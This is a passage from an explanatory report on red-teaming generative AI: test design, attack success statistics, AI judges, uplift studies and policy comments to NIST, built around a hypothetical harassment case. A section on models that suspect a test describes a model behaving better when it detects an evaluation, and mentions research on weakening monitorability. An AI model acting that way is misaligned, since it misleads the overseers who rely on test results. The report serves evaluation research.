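NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, but the scores within each row show how results varied by testing method. The television guide scored worst in normal use, the meal planner scored worst on a short list of fixed questions, and only the travel planner scored worst in red-teaming. An organisation that red-teams its product but never watches ordinary people use it may therefore miss the larger problem. NIST also lists a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, dated 18 September 2026.

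### Running a pilot

A pilot is a small trial of the exercise. In the candidate's case, two testers could work for a day while two judges independently assess the same 40 posts. If the judges disagree about 12 of them, the developer should rewrite the definition of a usable post before paying for the full test. The developer should then leave the pilot's results out of the final count, because the judges used the old definition.

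The pilot should also catch questions that force a bad answer. Some testers in Singapore's 2024 exercise asked a model which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime and insisted on a choice. IMDA noted that the model might be choosing whichever group came first. Asking again with the order reversed would show whether it still chose the same group.

The budget also needs to cover judging. If two judges each spent three minutes on every one of the 2,209 answers that the Singapore experts flagged, judging would take about 220 person-hours, roughly the same as 54 people testing for four hours each. IMDA called annotation the hardest part of the project and found that some reviewers struggled to finish on time.

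### Carrying out the test

Testers need training and written limits before they start. IMDA gave its 2026 testers a practice application, banned them from overloading the systems, guessing codes by brute force or sharing answers, and limited their use of AI tools. Such rules keep a competition fair but may not suit a realistic test. A real abuser can use another chatbot to help write requests, so the developer in the candidate's case should let some testers do the same.

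The scoring system affects how people test. In 2024, IMDA gave three points for a success with one message, two points for two messages and one point for three. It wanted short examples to turn into an automated test, and 86% of the experts' upheld answers came from a single message. But the scoring discouraged long conversations, in which a model might gradually give way. The developer should give at least a few testers the attacker's full two weeks.

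The team also needs someone to call when something goes wrong, and Japan AISI recommends agreeing on who that is in advance. A tester should stop and call that person if the system produces an image that may be illegal, reveals a real person's address or sends something outside the test environment. After the exercise, the team closes its temporary accounts and restores any settings it changed.

### Pay and welfare

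Public competitions often rely on prizes. DEF CON's winners received a graphics card, and IMDA gave small prizes in 2026. Prizes attract enthusiasts cheaply, but someone who can't afford an unpaid day won't take part. Hourly pay that covers training, breaks and record-keeping is fairer for expert work. Paying only for successful attacks would encourage testers to repeat easy tricks and leave their failures unrecorded.

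Testing for sexual abuse or threats can also distress people. The organiser should describe the material honestly before anyone agrees to take part, limit the daily hours, and let testers stop without losing pay. Judges need the same protection, because they may see more of the worst material than any tester. Software can blur pictures until a judge needs to see them, and counselling should remain available after the exercise ends.

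Survivors of abuse have knowledge that other testers lack, but they do not need to write abusive requests. They could instead help design the scenarios, explain why a polite message is frightening, or review the scoring rules. Before the volunteer agrees to let the team use her photograph, she should know what kind of pictures may result, who will see them and when the team will delete them. She should also be able to withdraw.

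### Protection for outside researchers

Testers under contract can settle their legal position in advance. Japan AISI suggests that the contract cover confidentiality, security, subcontracting, audits and responsibility for any damage. Researchers who test a product uninvited have no such agreement, and developers' terms commonly forbid attempts to bypass safeguards. A researcher who finds a serious flaw may therefore lose her account or receive a legal threat.

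A developer can reassure researchers by publishing a policy that says which products people may test, what they must not do and where to send reports. The developer should also promise not to sue anyone who follows the policy or close their account. This promise can't protect a researcher from prosecution or a claim by someone whose photograph she used, so the legal limits on testing for sexual images still apply.

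HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (2026) points to growing official support for security testing. It describes ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard published in late 2025 that sets basic security requirements for AI. HackerOne, which sells security testing services, sees independent researchers as critical to the testing that the standard encourages. But a technical standard gives nobody legal immunity, and a policy on security flaws may not cover social harms. A researcher who reports that a chatbot writes abuse about women could be told that this is not a security problem, so the developer should say explicitly that it accepts such reports.

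### Records and reports

The team should record every attempt, including the failures, because it can't calculate an attack success rate without them. For each attempt, it needs:

- the date, language, product version and settings;
- the full conversation and any files;
- the tester's access and the time spent;
- each judge's decision, with a reason for difficult cases.

Automatic records are more reliable than memory. In ARIA, NIST also asked red-teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, and whether any harmful results fell outside the scenario. The last question is useful in any exercise, since a tester trying to get a fake picture of a candidate may notice the chatbot offering to find the candidate's address.

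Under the Japanese procedure, the attack planner writes a report and checks it for factual errors with the product's manager, who then prepares the final version. The manager knows the product best and has to fix it, but also has a reason to make the findings sound less serious. Senior managers should therefore receive the red team's original report too.

The developer should then publish the question the exercise tested, the kinds of testers, their access and time, the number of attempts, the scoring rules, the results, and what it fixed. Outsiders can't judge the test without these details, as with UNESCO's anonymous model. The developer should withhold requests that still get past the model's safeguards, the abusive pictures, private data, and the names of testers who could face harassment.

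IMDA published some successful requests from 2026. This posed little immediate danger because the applications were simulations with invented secrets, although people could try similar methods elsewhere. For a live product that makes sexual pictures, it is safer to publish only a general description of the weakness and share the full details with the developer and trusted investigators. Secrecy should have a time limit. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, but victims can't wait that long when a product is producing abuse every day, and the developer may have to switch the feature off at once.

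### Fixing and retesting

The developer should repair the most urgent and dangerous flaws first and give each repair to a named person with a deadline. Japan AISI suggests confirming a repair by checking the settings, reviewing documents or, if necessary, red-teaming again. For a serious harm, reviewing documents is not enough, because they can confirm that someone changed a filter but not that the filter now works.

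In a retest, testers first repeat the old attempts, which takes little effort with automated tools. People who don't know the details of the repair then try new ones, which should show whether the fix is too narrow, as X's rule on bikinis was. Finally, testers repeat the lawful requests to check that the chatbot still makes campaign posters.

The first full exercise should take place before release, and more must follow. Japan AISI recommends further tests when new threats appear, or when the developer changes the model, its instructions or its safeguards. The county should also retest its chatbot whenever it replaces a leaflet and before voter registration opens.

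## Reading the results and their limits

A red team usually reports an attack success rate, which is the share of test attempts that produce the harmful result it is looking for. Suppose the expert team in the candidate's case tries 400 times to get a sexual picture of the consenting volunteer and succeeds 12 times. The attack success rate is 12 ÷ 400 = 3%. (These figures are invented, like the others for this case.)

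The rate depends on what the team counts as an attempt. If each attempt was a conversation of ten messages, the team could also report 12 successes in 4,000 messages, or 0.3%. The conversation is the better unit here, because the attacker wants the picture and doesn't care how many messages it takes. The rate also depends on the requests. If the team added 400 crude requests that any filter would stop, the rate would halve to 1.5% without any change to the product. Two rates are therefore comparable only if the teams used similar requests, the same unit and the same scoring rules.

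### Chance and persistence

If the team repeated the test, it would probably not get exactly 12 successes again. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. With success rate p, number of attempts n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.03 and n = 400, the interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. NIST notes that some presentations of benchmark results omit error bars and other basic signs of uncertainty. Red-team reports can omit them too.

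The interval is especially useful after a repair. Suppose the developer changes its filter and the team then succeeds in six of 400 attempts. The rate has halved, but the new interval (about 0.7% to 3.2%) overlaps the old one, and a difference this large could easily arise by chance. The developer needs more attempts before it can say that the new filter works better.

Harm also remains possible when every attempt fails. If the team fails 300 times in a row, the true success rate could still be about 1%, because a system with that rate would have no failures in 300 attempts about 5% of the time. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives the approximate upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence, so the developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to lower that limit to 0.1%.

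At a 3% success rate per try, an attacker who makes 20 independent tries has about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97²⁰). Using the two ends of the Wilson interval gives about 29% and 65%. Real tries are rarely independent. An attacker who repeats the same refused request may never succeed, while one who learns from each refusal may need fewer than 20 tries. The team should therefore also report how many testers got the picture within the attacker's two weeks.

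The Wilson interval also assumes that attempts are independent. If one tester found one trick and used it for all 12 successes, the 400 attempts contain less information than 400 independent attempts would. NIST's statistical guidance highlights generalised linear mixed models, which can account for the tendency of results from the same tester or the same request to be alike. As ExecutiveGov reports, these models can measure uncertainty more precisely than simpler methods if the analyst specifies them correctly.

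### Errors by the judge

So far the calculation assumes the judge is always right. With thousands of outputs to assess, many teams use an AI model as the judge, and it misses some harmful outputs and flags some harmless ones. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs it flags.

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

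Suppose the judge has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate, and the true attack success rate is 3%. The reported rate is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.97 = 0.0755, or about 7.6%. Out of 400 outputs, the judge flags about 11 of the 12 harmful ones and about 19 of the 388 harmless ones. Most of its flags are wrong, even though it seems fairly accurate, because harmless outputs are much more common.

A team that knows both error rates can work backwards:

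true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.0755 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.03, the correct 3%. But the result is only as accurate as the team's estimates of the judge's error rates. If the team found the 5% false-alarm rate by checking 100 harmless outputs, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the corrected attack success rate would be just over 6%. With one above 7.6%, it would be negative, which is impossible and would show that the team's estimates of the judge's error rates were wrong.

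For a rare harm, it's usually simpler for people to check every picture the judge flags. Here they would review about 30 pictures, confirm about 11, and divide that by the judge's 90% sensitivity to get about 12. They would also need to check a sample of unflagged pictures to measure the judge's sensitivity.

False alarms also make improvements look smaller. If new safeguards cut the true rate from 3% to 1%, this judge's reported rate would fall only from 7.6% to about 5.9%, so the developer might abandon safeguards that work. NIST still lists how to reliably use and validate AI judges among the open questions in AI measurement.

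### Test rates and ordinary use

An attack success rate of 3% doesn't mean that 3% of customers' pictures are abusive. The testers spent all 400 attempts trying to get one harmful result, whereas most customers want birthday cards or product photographs. To estimate the harm in ordinary use, the developer also needs to know how often people ask for it:

harmful pictures per day = requests per day × share seeking such a picture × success rate

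If customers make 10 million requests a day and one in 50,000 is for a sexual picture of a real person, a system with a 3% attack success rate will receive 200 such requests and produce six of these pictures a day. The share of such requests can rise suddenly, as it did when people discovered that Grok would make these pictures from photographs on X. A hundredfold rise would mean 600 pictures a day, even if the product and its attack success rate stayed the same.

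The number of failures a team finds in each category is also a poor guide to which harms are most common. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes testers with limited time who kept probing one risk area because harmful outputs were easy to get there. Areas that needed more complicated attacks may have gone untested. A team that reports 200 insults and two threats may have found more insults only because they were quicker to obtain.

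Some failures occur in ordinary use, without an attacker. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from a network of government AI institutes, has a separate category for propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. For the picture-editing chatbot, testers could request 1,000 ordinary campaign posters and count how often it gives a woman candidate a lower neckline than in her photograph. A red team trying to force a nude picture would probably miss this failure.

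### Baselines and uplift

The developer also needs a baseline to compare its 3% with, because it can't tell from the rate alone what the chatbot added. NIST observes that many evaluations lack a relevant human or other non-AI baseline.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with the AI system than with the other tools available. On 24 November 2026, NIST asked for comments on SP 2400-801, its first public draft on how to evaluate uplift (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). The comment period runs until 22 February 2027, so developers don't yet have a settled NIST method to follow.

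The usual way to measure uplift is an experiment with people. For the candidate's case, the developer could randomly divide 60 volunteers with ordinary computer skills into two groups. Both groups may use the usual software and search engines, but only one may also use the chatbot. Everyone has two weeks to produce 50 usable abusive posts about the invented candidate. Judges then score the posts without knowing which group each person was in.

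Suppose 24 of the 30 people with the chatbot succeed, compared with 18 of the 30 without it. The uplift is 80% − 60% = 20 percentage points. But with such small groups, the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +43 points, so the result is consistent with the chatbot adding nothing. The developer would need about 80 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points.

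The choice of baseline can change the result more than the choice of model. If the comparison group may also use a rival's chatbot, the measured uplift might fall to almost nothing, although the developer's own product is no less capable. A developer that always compares a new model with last year's models can also report a series of small increases that add up to a large one, such as five releases that each add four points, for a total of 20. It should keep one fixed baseline, such as the tools available before chatbots, and report it beside the current one. Participants can also distort the results, because they may be less motivated than a real abuser and they become better at using AI during a long study.

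#### Whether uplift suits harassment and election harms

Measuring uplift suits weapons risks because few people can make a biological weapon, and the worry is that a model might give that ability to someone who lacks it. Because almost anyone can already write a threat, a study that measures only whether people can produce abusive posts could find no uplift for harassment, even if a chatbot makes the posts far easier to produce.

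In the candidate's case, one person published about 300 posts. Writing them by hand would take 25 hours if each took five minutes. With a chatbot, the person may need only half a minute to check each post, or two and a half hours in total. He could have written the posts without a chatbot, but the time saved might draw in many people who would never spend 25 hours on a grudge. For harms like this, testers should measure usable posts per hour, the cost of each post, the number of convincing voices and languages, and how much human work remains.

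There is also a good argument for keeping uplift. Without a baseline, a developer could blame its product for abuse that would have happened anyway, or a campaign group could blame it for an election result that would have been the same without it. Cheaper output doesn't necessarily cause more harm. Ten times as many posts may reach the same 500 residents, and Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of hidden persuasion barely moved opinions. So the developer should treat time and cost as measures of what an attacker can produce, and use other evidence to judge how the posts affect the candidate and the voters.

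### Red-teaming as "security theater"

"Security theater" means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argue that red-teaming comes close to this when companies or officials offer it as the answer to every AI risk. They studied six red-teaming exercises on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, surveyed the research literature, and read the public comments on NIST's 2023 request for information.

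The exercises had little in common. Some organisers ran one round, while others used early results to decide what to test next. Most set broad goals such as finding "harmful" behaviour, and only a few looked for something specific. Organisers published examples of harmful outputs in three of the six cases and released the full set of attacks, 38,961 of them, in only one. They usually disclosed the cost of crowdworkers but not of experts.

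Feffer and colleagues conclude from this that the term "red-teaming" is too loose to support regulation. If almost any testing counts as red-teaming and nobody has to publish the results, a company can reassure regulators by announcing that it has done some. Feffer and colleagues do accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private.

Their evidence comes from six exercises, chosen because public reports existed, so it can't represent the whole industry, and the companies may have done other testing that they never disclosed. Some organisers have since become more open, as IMDA was about its 2026 exercise in Singapore. But the EU's rule requires developers only to document their adversarial testing, so disclosure remains a problem even where testing is compulsory.

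*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by a team at Microsoft, acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current red-teaming. It argues that good red-teaming goes beyond testing a model's safety with fixed questions and imitates real attacks on whole systems, and it supports this with case studies and eight lessons. The paper shows that a company can do red-teaming on a large scale with a clear threat model, but not that the tested products harmed fewer people as a result. Microsoft was also testing its own products.

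*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) accepts much of the criticism but proposes reform. It describes red-teaming as a critical thinking exercise, developed in war games and cybersecurity, that AI companies have narrowed to a search for technical weaknesses in models. On this view, red-teaming is still useful as a small part of a larger set of tools.

One confirmed picture of the volunteer proves that the system can produce such pictures, however vague the term "red-teaming" may be, but failing to get one is much weaker evidence that it can't. The "theater" criticism is therefore strongest against a company that says it found no problems and publishes no details, and weakest against a team that found a problem and got it fixed.

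Making red-teaming a pass-or-fail requirement could reduce what it finds. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier work on security red teams, according to which red-teaming "is not an audit" and people may share less about weaknesses if they treat it as one. If a developer can't sell a chatbot until the red team finds nothing, its managers have a reason to hire a less capable team.

### Models that suspect a test

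A well-designed test can still mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Suppose a hypothetical model gives a harmful answer in 1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and 10% of the others. If it classifies 95% of test cases as tests, the red team will measure a rate of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 1.5%. If it classifies only 10% of ordinary conversations as tests, the real rate will be 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10%, or 9.1%. With more attempts, the red team would only measure the wrong rate more precisely.

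One check is to compare the cases in which the model showed suspicion with those in which it did not. But if it showed suspicion in 95% of 400 cases, the second group has only 20. Even if none of those 20 went wrong, the true failure rate among such cases could be as high as 14%.

Suspicion of a test is probably less of a problem in the candidate's case than in tests of AI agents, because someone who uploads a photograph and asks for an edit looks much like any other customer. But an invented candidate in a county that doesn't exist, with a website made the day before, could reveal the test. Testers can make the setting more realistic by using material from past cases and changing the personal details. They should also compare their results with what happens after release.

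That comparison is becoming harder for AI agents. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests new models before their release, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically have one AI agent watch another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. So a developer can't assume that its monitors will catch what its tests have missed.

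### Filling the gaps with other evidence

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a program can score, are easy to repeat after every update and suit comparisons between versions because the questions stay the same. However, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for making evaluations valid and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge". Developers can also train a model on public questions, deliberately or not. A NIST platform announced in July 2026 may help because it grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), but it covers only selected areas. The privacy organisation EPIC (2026) and 17 other civil society groups asked NIST to encourage benchmarks for particular fields such as housing and lending, where a general test could easily miss discrimination.

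Field tests can reveal what testers never thought to try, but they are a poor way to look for rare abuse, because a trial with 500 customers may not include anyone who wants to humiliate a neighbour.

Incident records show what went wrong in real use, so they are the best check on whether a red team looked in the right places. If customers and victims report ten kinds of serious failure in the six months after release, and the red team had found four of them, it caught 40% of the reported kinds. The other six should go into the next threat model.

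Records of this kind are still patchy. After its May 2026 workshop, NIST listed evidence collection, the sharing of incident information, and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work. The ten voluntary practices in the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA include keeping evidence, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. But the guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, so the makers of a picture-editing chatbot may not think it applies to them. The candidate's case might appear only in a police file and a social media platform's complaints, where the developer would never see it.

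NIST's draft framework for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), called TEVV-Athlon, offers a way to combine these sources. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the August draft, NIST AI 200-2, as a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. The system goes through a set of "events", somewhat like those in a decathlon, and each event produces data on something the organisation wants to measure. The method covers agents, language models and older statistical systems. NIST took comments until 6 October.

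The developer in the candidate's case could plan its events like this:

| What it wants to know | Event | A worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Can one attacker get the material? | Red-team exercise lasting two weeks | Any tester gets both the picture and 50 posts |
| Did an update weaken the safeguards? | The same 1,000 requests after each update | A clear rise in harmful answers |
| Does the system sexualise women unasked? | 1,000 ordinary poster requests | More altered necklines for women than for men |
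| How much work does it save an abuser? | Uplift study | The posts take one evening instead of several |

A developer that designs its own assessment can fit it to the harm, but it can also choose events that its product will pass. Buyers will find it hard to compare two products if their developers ran different events. Developers should therefore publish their reasons for choosing each event and run at least one event that other companies also use.

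### A checklist for judging a red-team report

Feffer and colleagues list questions to ask before, during and after a red-teaming exercise, and several of the questions below come from their list. If a published report answers few of them, readers can conclude only that some testing took place.

- What harm was the team looking for, and what level of risk had the developer agreed to accept before testing began? A limit chosen afterwards can fit any result.
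- Which version and safeguards did the team test, and do customers now use the same ones?
- Did the testers have the time, skill and access of a realistic attacker?
- Who chose and paid them? The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors whom the companies selected.
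- How many attempts did they make, what counted as one, and how wide is the interval around the rate?
- How often did the judges disagree, and did anyone measure the false-alarm rate of an automated judge?
- How many lawful requests did the system refuse?
- What would an attacker have achieved without the system, and how much longer would it have taken?
- Did the team look for signs that the model suspected a test?
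- Which harms, languages and groups of people did the team leave out?
- Who is responsible for each repair, and did a retest show that it worked?
- Since release, has anyone reported a serious failure that the team missed?

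## What organisations told the standards bodies

A standards body could tell developers to answer these questions, but organisations disagree about how much it should demand. NIST asked for their views through its RFI, which closed in February 2024, and on two drafts of its misuse guidance (NIST AI 800-1), in September 2024 and March 2025. AI companies, trade associations, civil rights groups and researchers replied, some two or three times.

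### Which harms should come first

The Center for American Progress (2024), a liberal think tank in Washington, wanted NIST to put elections first. More than 2 billion people in over 50 countries were due to vote in 2024, and forgers had already used AI to damage candidates in Slovakia and Argentina. It also reasoned that voluntary guidance could have an unusually large effect on companies, because Congress was unlikely to pass a law on AI in elections that year.

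For other harms, it suggested that NIST borrow a list from draft rules by the White House budget office, which named 22 government uses of AI presumed to affect people's safety or rights, such as law enforcement and emotion detection. NIST's own framework gives only broad groups, like harm to people, so borrowing the list would save work and give companies and federal agencies a common starting point. The list would suit the city whose police summarise posts about demonstrations, but it fits the county board candidate less well because her attacker may have been a private person using an ordinary app.

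NIST's first draft on misuse left out bias, discrimination and hallucination. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, and Data & Society, a research institute, objected (CDT and Data & Society, 2024). They pointed out that someone can misuse a model to discriminate. They cited researchers who bypassed a model's safeguards and got it to respond to a request for a video game that rewards violence against minorities.

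They also argued that developers can't separate bias from the harms that NIST did include. Sexual deepfakes mostly target women and LGBTQ people, so a developer who ignores prejudice may misunderstand who attacks whom. Remedies can also discriminate against LGBTQ people. Automated filters for training data often remove a disproportionate number of images of them, and a tool for detecting fake intimate images could fail them too.

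The argument about deliberate discrimination is the strongest of these, because it follows from NIST's own definition of misuse. CDT and Data & Society also wrote that bias and false information are probably at least as common as other misuse, which is less convincing because they gave no figures. In March 2025 CDT, without Data & Society, accepted the second draft's narrow scope. It agreed that one document can't practically cover every risk, but stressed that developers should still deal with the risks NIST had left out.

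The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in its comment on the first draft of *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, wanted developers to give priority to AI that makes it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, or to create new ones that could start a pandemic. It argued that nobody can test a model for every biological crime or accident, and that there may be little chance of stopping a pandemic once it begins. Developers had also been testing for different dangers under different assumptions, which made it harder to agree on protections.

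These groups based their priorities on different things: the election calendar, the people who suffer most, and the size and permanence of the damage. More evidence would not settle the order, because people who agree on the evidence can still disagree about which of these matters most. A developer can partly avoid the choice by hiring both a virologist and a specialist in online abuse, who would not do each other's work anyway. NIST has less freedom because the same small staff has to write all the guidance.

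Several groups also wanted NIST to address harm that nobody intends. The Johns Hopkins specialists warned that testing can itself cause an accident. A red team might get a biological model to produce a new and dangerous design, and the only way to confirm the danger might be to make the organism. They recommended testing with harmless substitutes. MIRI (2024), a research institute that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people, asked for guidance on accidents and on misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called misalignment as important as misuse in its *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In Stanford HAI's *Response to US AI Safety Institute's Request for Comment*, scholars at Stanford also asked for guidance on other risks.

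Groups with little else in common objected to the same boundary, but they differed on the remedy. Johns Hopkins, MIRI and the Center for AI Policy would have accepted a separate document. CDT and Data & Society, at least in 2024, wanted everything in one document because they thought the harms interact.

### Added risk or total risk

Many respondents wanted NIST to judge a model by its marginal, or added, risk. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) gives the example of the company's own uplift study on biological threats, conducted with experts and students. The study found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet and other ordinary sources, too small to be conclusive. That result is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

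Princeton CITP (2024), a university centre for technology policy, applied the same idea to releases. It said that if a new model adds little risk, its developer should consider alternatives to delaying the release, such as helping likely targets defend themselves. The AI Alliance, which speaks for developers of open models (those anyone can download and alter), also wanted NIST to use marginal risk. Stanford HAI's scholars wanted developers to remain free to release open models unless there was evidence of added risk.

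MIRI drew the opposite conclusion from the lack of evidence. It argued that testers may easily underestimate what a powerful model can do, and that uncertainty often calls for more caution. It preferred that developers keep such models on their own servers, where they can withdraw access, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. If the tests are too weak to show whether a model adds risk, the Stanford scholars would let the developer release it, while MIRI might not.

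A company could also use marginal risk to excuse social harms, for example by arguing that its picture editor adds no risk because a dozen other apps already undress people in photographs. In a footnote, the Frontier Model Forum (2024), a non-profit founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, supports using marginal risk for weapons but says total risk may suit some harms to society better. For harmful bias, it considers whether a system is biased at all more important than whether it is more biased than its rivals. A women's group could apply the same reasoning to intimate images and cite the footnote to any company that belongs to the Forum.

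### How to imagine an attacker

In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, complained that companies use the word "red-teaming" for very different activities. They wanted NIST to distinguish tests by a company's own staff, tests by outside experts, large public events, and "adversary simulation", in which skilled testers spend weeks pursuing a malicious goal with the resources of a real attacker.

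Their example is an exercise at RAND, a US research institute. RAND formed 14 teams of three researchers and had each team plan a fictional biological attack. Some teams had the internet and one of two language models, while the control teams had only the internet. Eight specialists in security and biology then judged the plans.

The cost of adversary simulation depends on whom the testers imitate. Ee and colleagues suspected that such simulation is too expensive for anything short of a catastrophe, which is reasonable if the attacker is a foreign intelligence service. They also report that OpenAI paid about 50 experts roughly $100 an hour to test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, or $50,000 to $200,000 in total. The attacker in the candidate's case has 42 hours and ordinary computer skills. Two testers who each spent 42 hours at the same rate would cost $8,400, plus the cost of judging their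 results.

They also called threat modelling essential, and described a threat model as a causal story of how an AI system could lead to a catastrophe. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford likewise recommends threat models for the most severe risks in its *Response to the RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the Executive Order*. A developer who followed this advice literally would write no threat model for the candidate. But the method doesn't require that limit, since a causal story can also lead to a less severe harm, such as a cancelled public meeting.

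RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) asked NIST for more specific advice about threat profiles, limits on acceptable risk, and bounty programmes, which pay people who report flaws. Researchers at Princeton CITP thought NIST had focused too much on the model itself. They expected the most serious threats to come from AI agents that can carry out multi-step attacks and adapt to defences. They wanted developers to build tests for such agents, including agents that run influence campaigns.

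They also argued that many of the best defences are where an attack arrives, which for disinformation is usually a social media platform. A developer could give platforms a private tool that recognises text from its chatbot. With that tool, the platform in the candidate's case might have noticed that one chatbot had written posts for 40 supposed residents. The researchers accepted that a more sophisticated attacker could avoid detection by using an open model. The tool also would not help if a former partner emailed one picture to the candidate's employer.

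Other respondents also raised concerns about AI agents. Omaar (2024) warned in *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* that misuse could spread through networks of agents. Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), five GovAI researchers writing in a personal capacity, noted that an agent's text may not reveal what it has done. They suggested that developers also monitor an agent's effects, and that agents identify themselves to the people and software they interact with.

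OpenAI, which relies heavily on red-teaming, warned NIST that red-teaming alone can't show how likely or how severe a harm is. It recommended using the failures that experts find as "seeds" for larger tests, in which specialists label many similar examples and the developer checks future models against them. In its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024), Data & Society described the methods of AI safety in general as contested and scientifically unproven, and wanted NIST to build agreement on better ones.

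### How much to ask of developers

SIIA (2024), a trade association with nearly 400 members in software and information services, told NIST that methods for measuring misuse were at an early stage. MIRI made a similar point and said the draft was too optimistic. SIIA wanted NIST to label a practice "aspirational" wherever no technical guidance for it existed, so that nobody would expect companies to do what they could not yet do. MIRI, by contrast, thought that a developer who couldn't measure a powerful model's abilities should perhaps not release the model widely.

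SIIA had good reason to worry about the wording of voluntary guidance, because lawmakers had started to write NIST's guidance into law, as in Colorado, and a vague recommendation might become a legal duty. SIIA's fear that people would expect developers to reduce the risk to zero is harder to support, because NIST let each developer choose how much risk to accept, as SIIA noted.

Schuett and colleagues wanted the amount of work required of developers to depend on the risk. They estimated that developers had released at least 180 models with tens of billions of parameters, and believed that few or none posed serious risks in 2024. They would ask the most of developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, since the amount of computing is a rough guide to a model's general abilities. Other developers could follow a lighter process, which would protect small companies from pointless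 paperwork.

It is a much worse guide to social harms, which small models can also cause. Schuett and colleagues also suggested that NIST exclude models that work only with images, arguing that they are not useful in a wide range of contexts. This might remove from the guidance the models that matter most to someone worried about fake intimate pictures.

NIST had proposed that developers estimate the risk of misuse and release a model only if that risk was below a limit they set themselves. Schuett and colleagues thought the estimates too unreliable for that and preferred capability thresholds. Under these, the developer tests whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing and, if it can, releases it only with adequate safeguards. MIRI also distrusted the estimates but still wanted numerical limits, which independent experts would at least examine. Its example was a chance of no more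 than 1 in 1,000 that releasing a model would lead to more than 1,000 deaths. For the most severe risks, it would also require developers to make a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe) and have outsiders assess it.

A limit on deaths would never apply to the attack on the candidate, but a capability threshold could. For example, the developer could agree in advance to withhold its chatbot if any tester succeeds.

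The respondents also disagreed about who should do the work. OpenAI said companies that build products on its models should red-team those products. SIIA wanted guidance for every company involved in supplying or using a model. The Center for American Progress wanted duties for both developers and their business customers, and was especially worried about the customers, who faced few or no safety requirements. It proposed that developers switch on content filters by default, provide a visible button for reporting abuse, and cut off customers who break the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2025) told NIST to add a practice for checking how well developers find and reduce misuse. Such a check could reveal, for example, that a developer's reporting button misses most of the abuse.

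Some of the proposed duties conflict. The Center for American Progress wanted developers to keep users' prompts and the system's answers for a period the industry would agree on. CDT warned against indiscriminate access to conversations, since people often tell chatbots very private things. Such records could help investigators find whoever attacked the candidate, but they might also expose a woman who has asked a chatbot how to leave a violent partner. CDT recommended monitoring methods that show the developer only anonymous, combined data. These methods can show that abuse is rising, but they would be less useful for identifying one abuser.

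Organisations were similarly divided over publication. MIRI wanted documents to be public unless a check showed they were dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum and SIIA feared that detailed reports would help attackers. The Forum proposed publishing some test questions and keeping the rest secret, which would let outsiders examine the method without giving developers the whole test to train on.

### What each group stood to gain

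Most respondents, including the non-profit groups, asked for something that would benefit them. Readers can use this to decide which claims to check, but it doesn't make the claims false.

| Group | Request | How it could benefit | Why the request may still be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customers should red-team their own products | Less responsibility for what customers build | A model's developer never sees the county's old leaflet |
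| SIIA | Label unproven practices "aspirational" | Fewer duties for its members if guidance becomes law | MIRI, which wants stricter limits, also found the draft too optimistic |
| AI Alliance | Judge open models by marginal risk | Fewer obstacles to releasing them | OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, also wants a baseline |
| CDT | Consult independent experts, including social scientists | More influence for groups like CDT | Engineers may not know how abusers spread pictures |
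| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Put pandemic risks first | More demand for its specialists | A pandemic may be impossible to stop once it starts |

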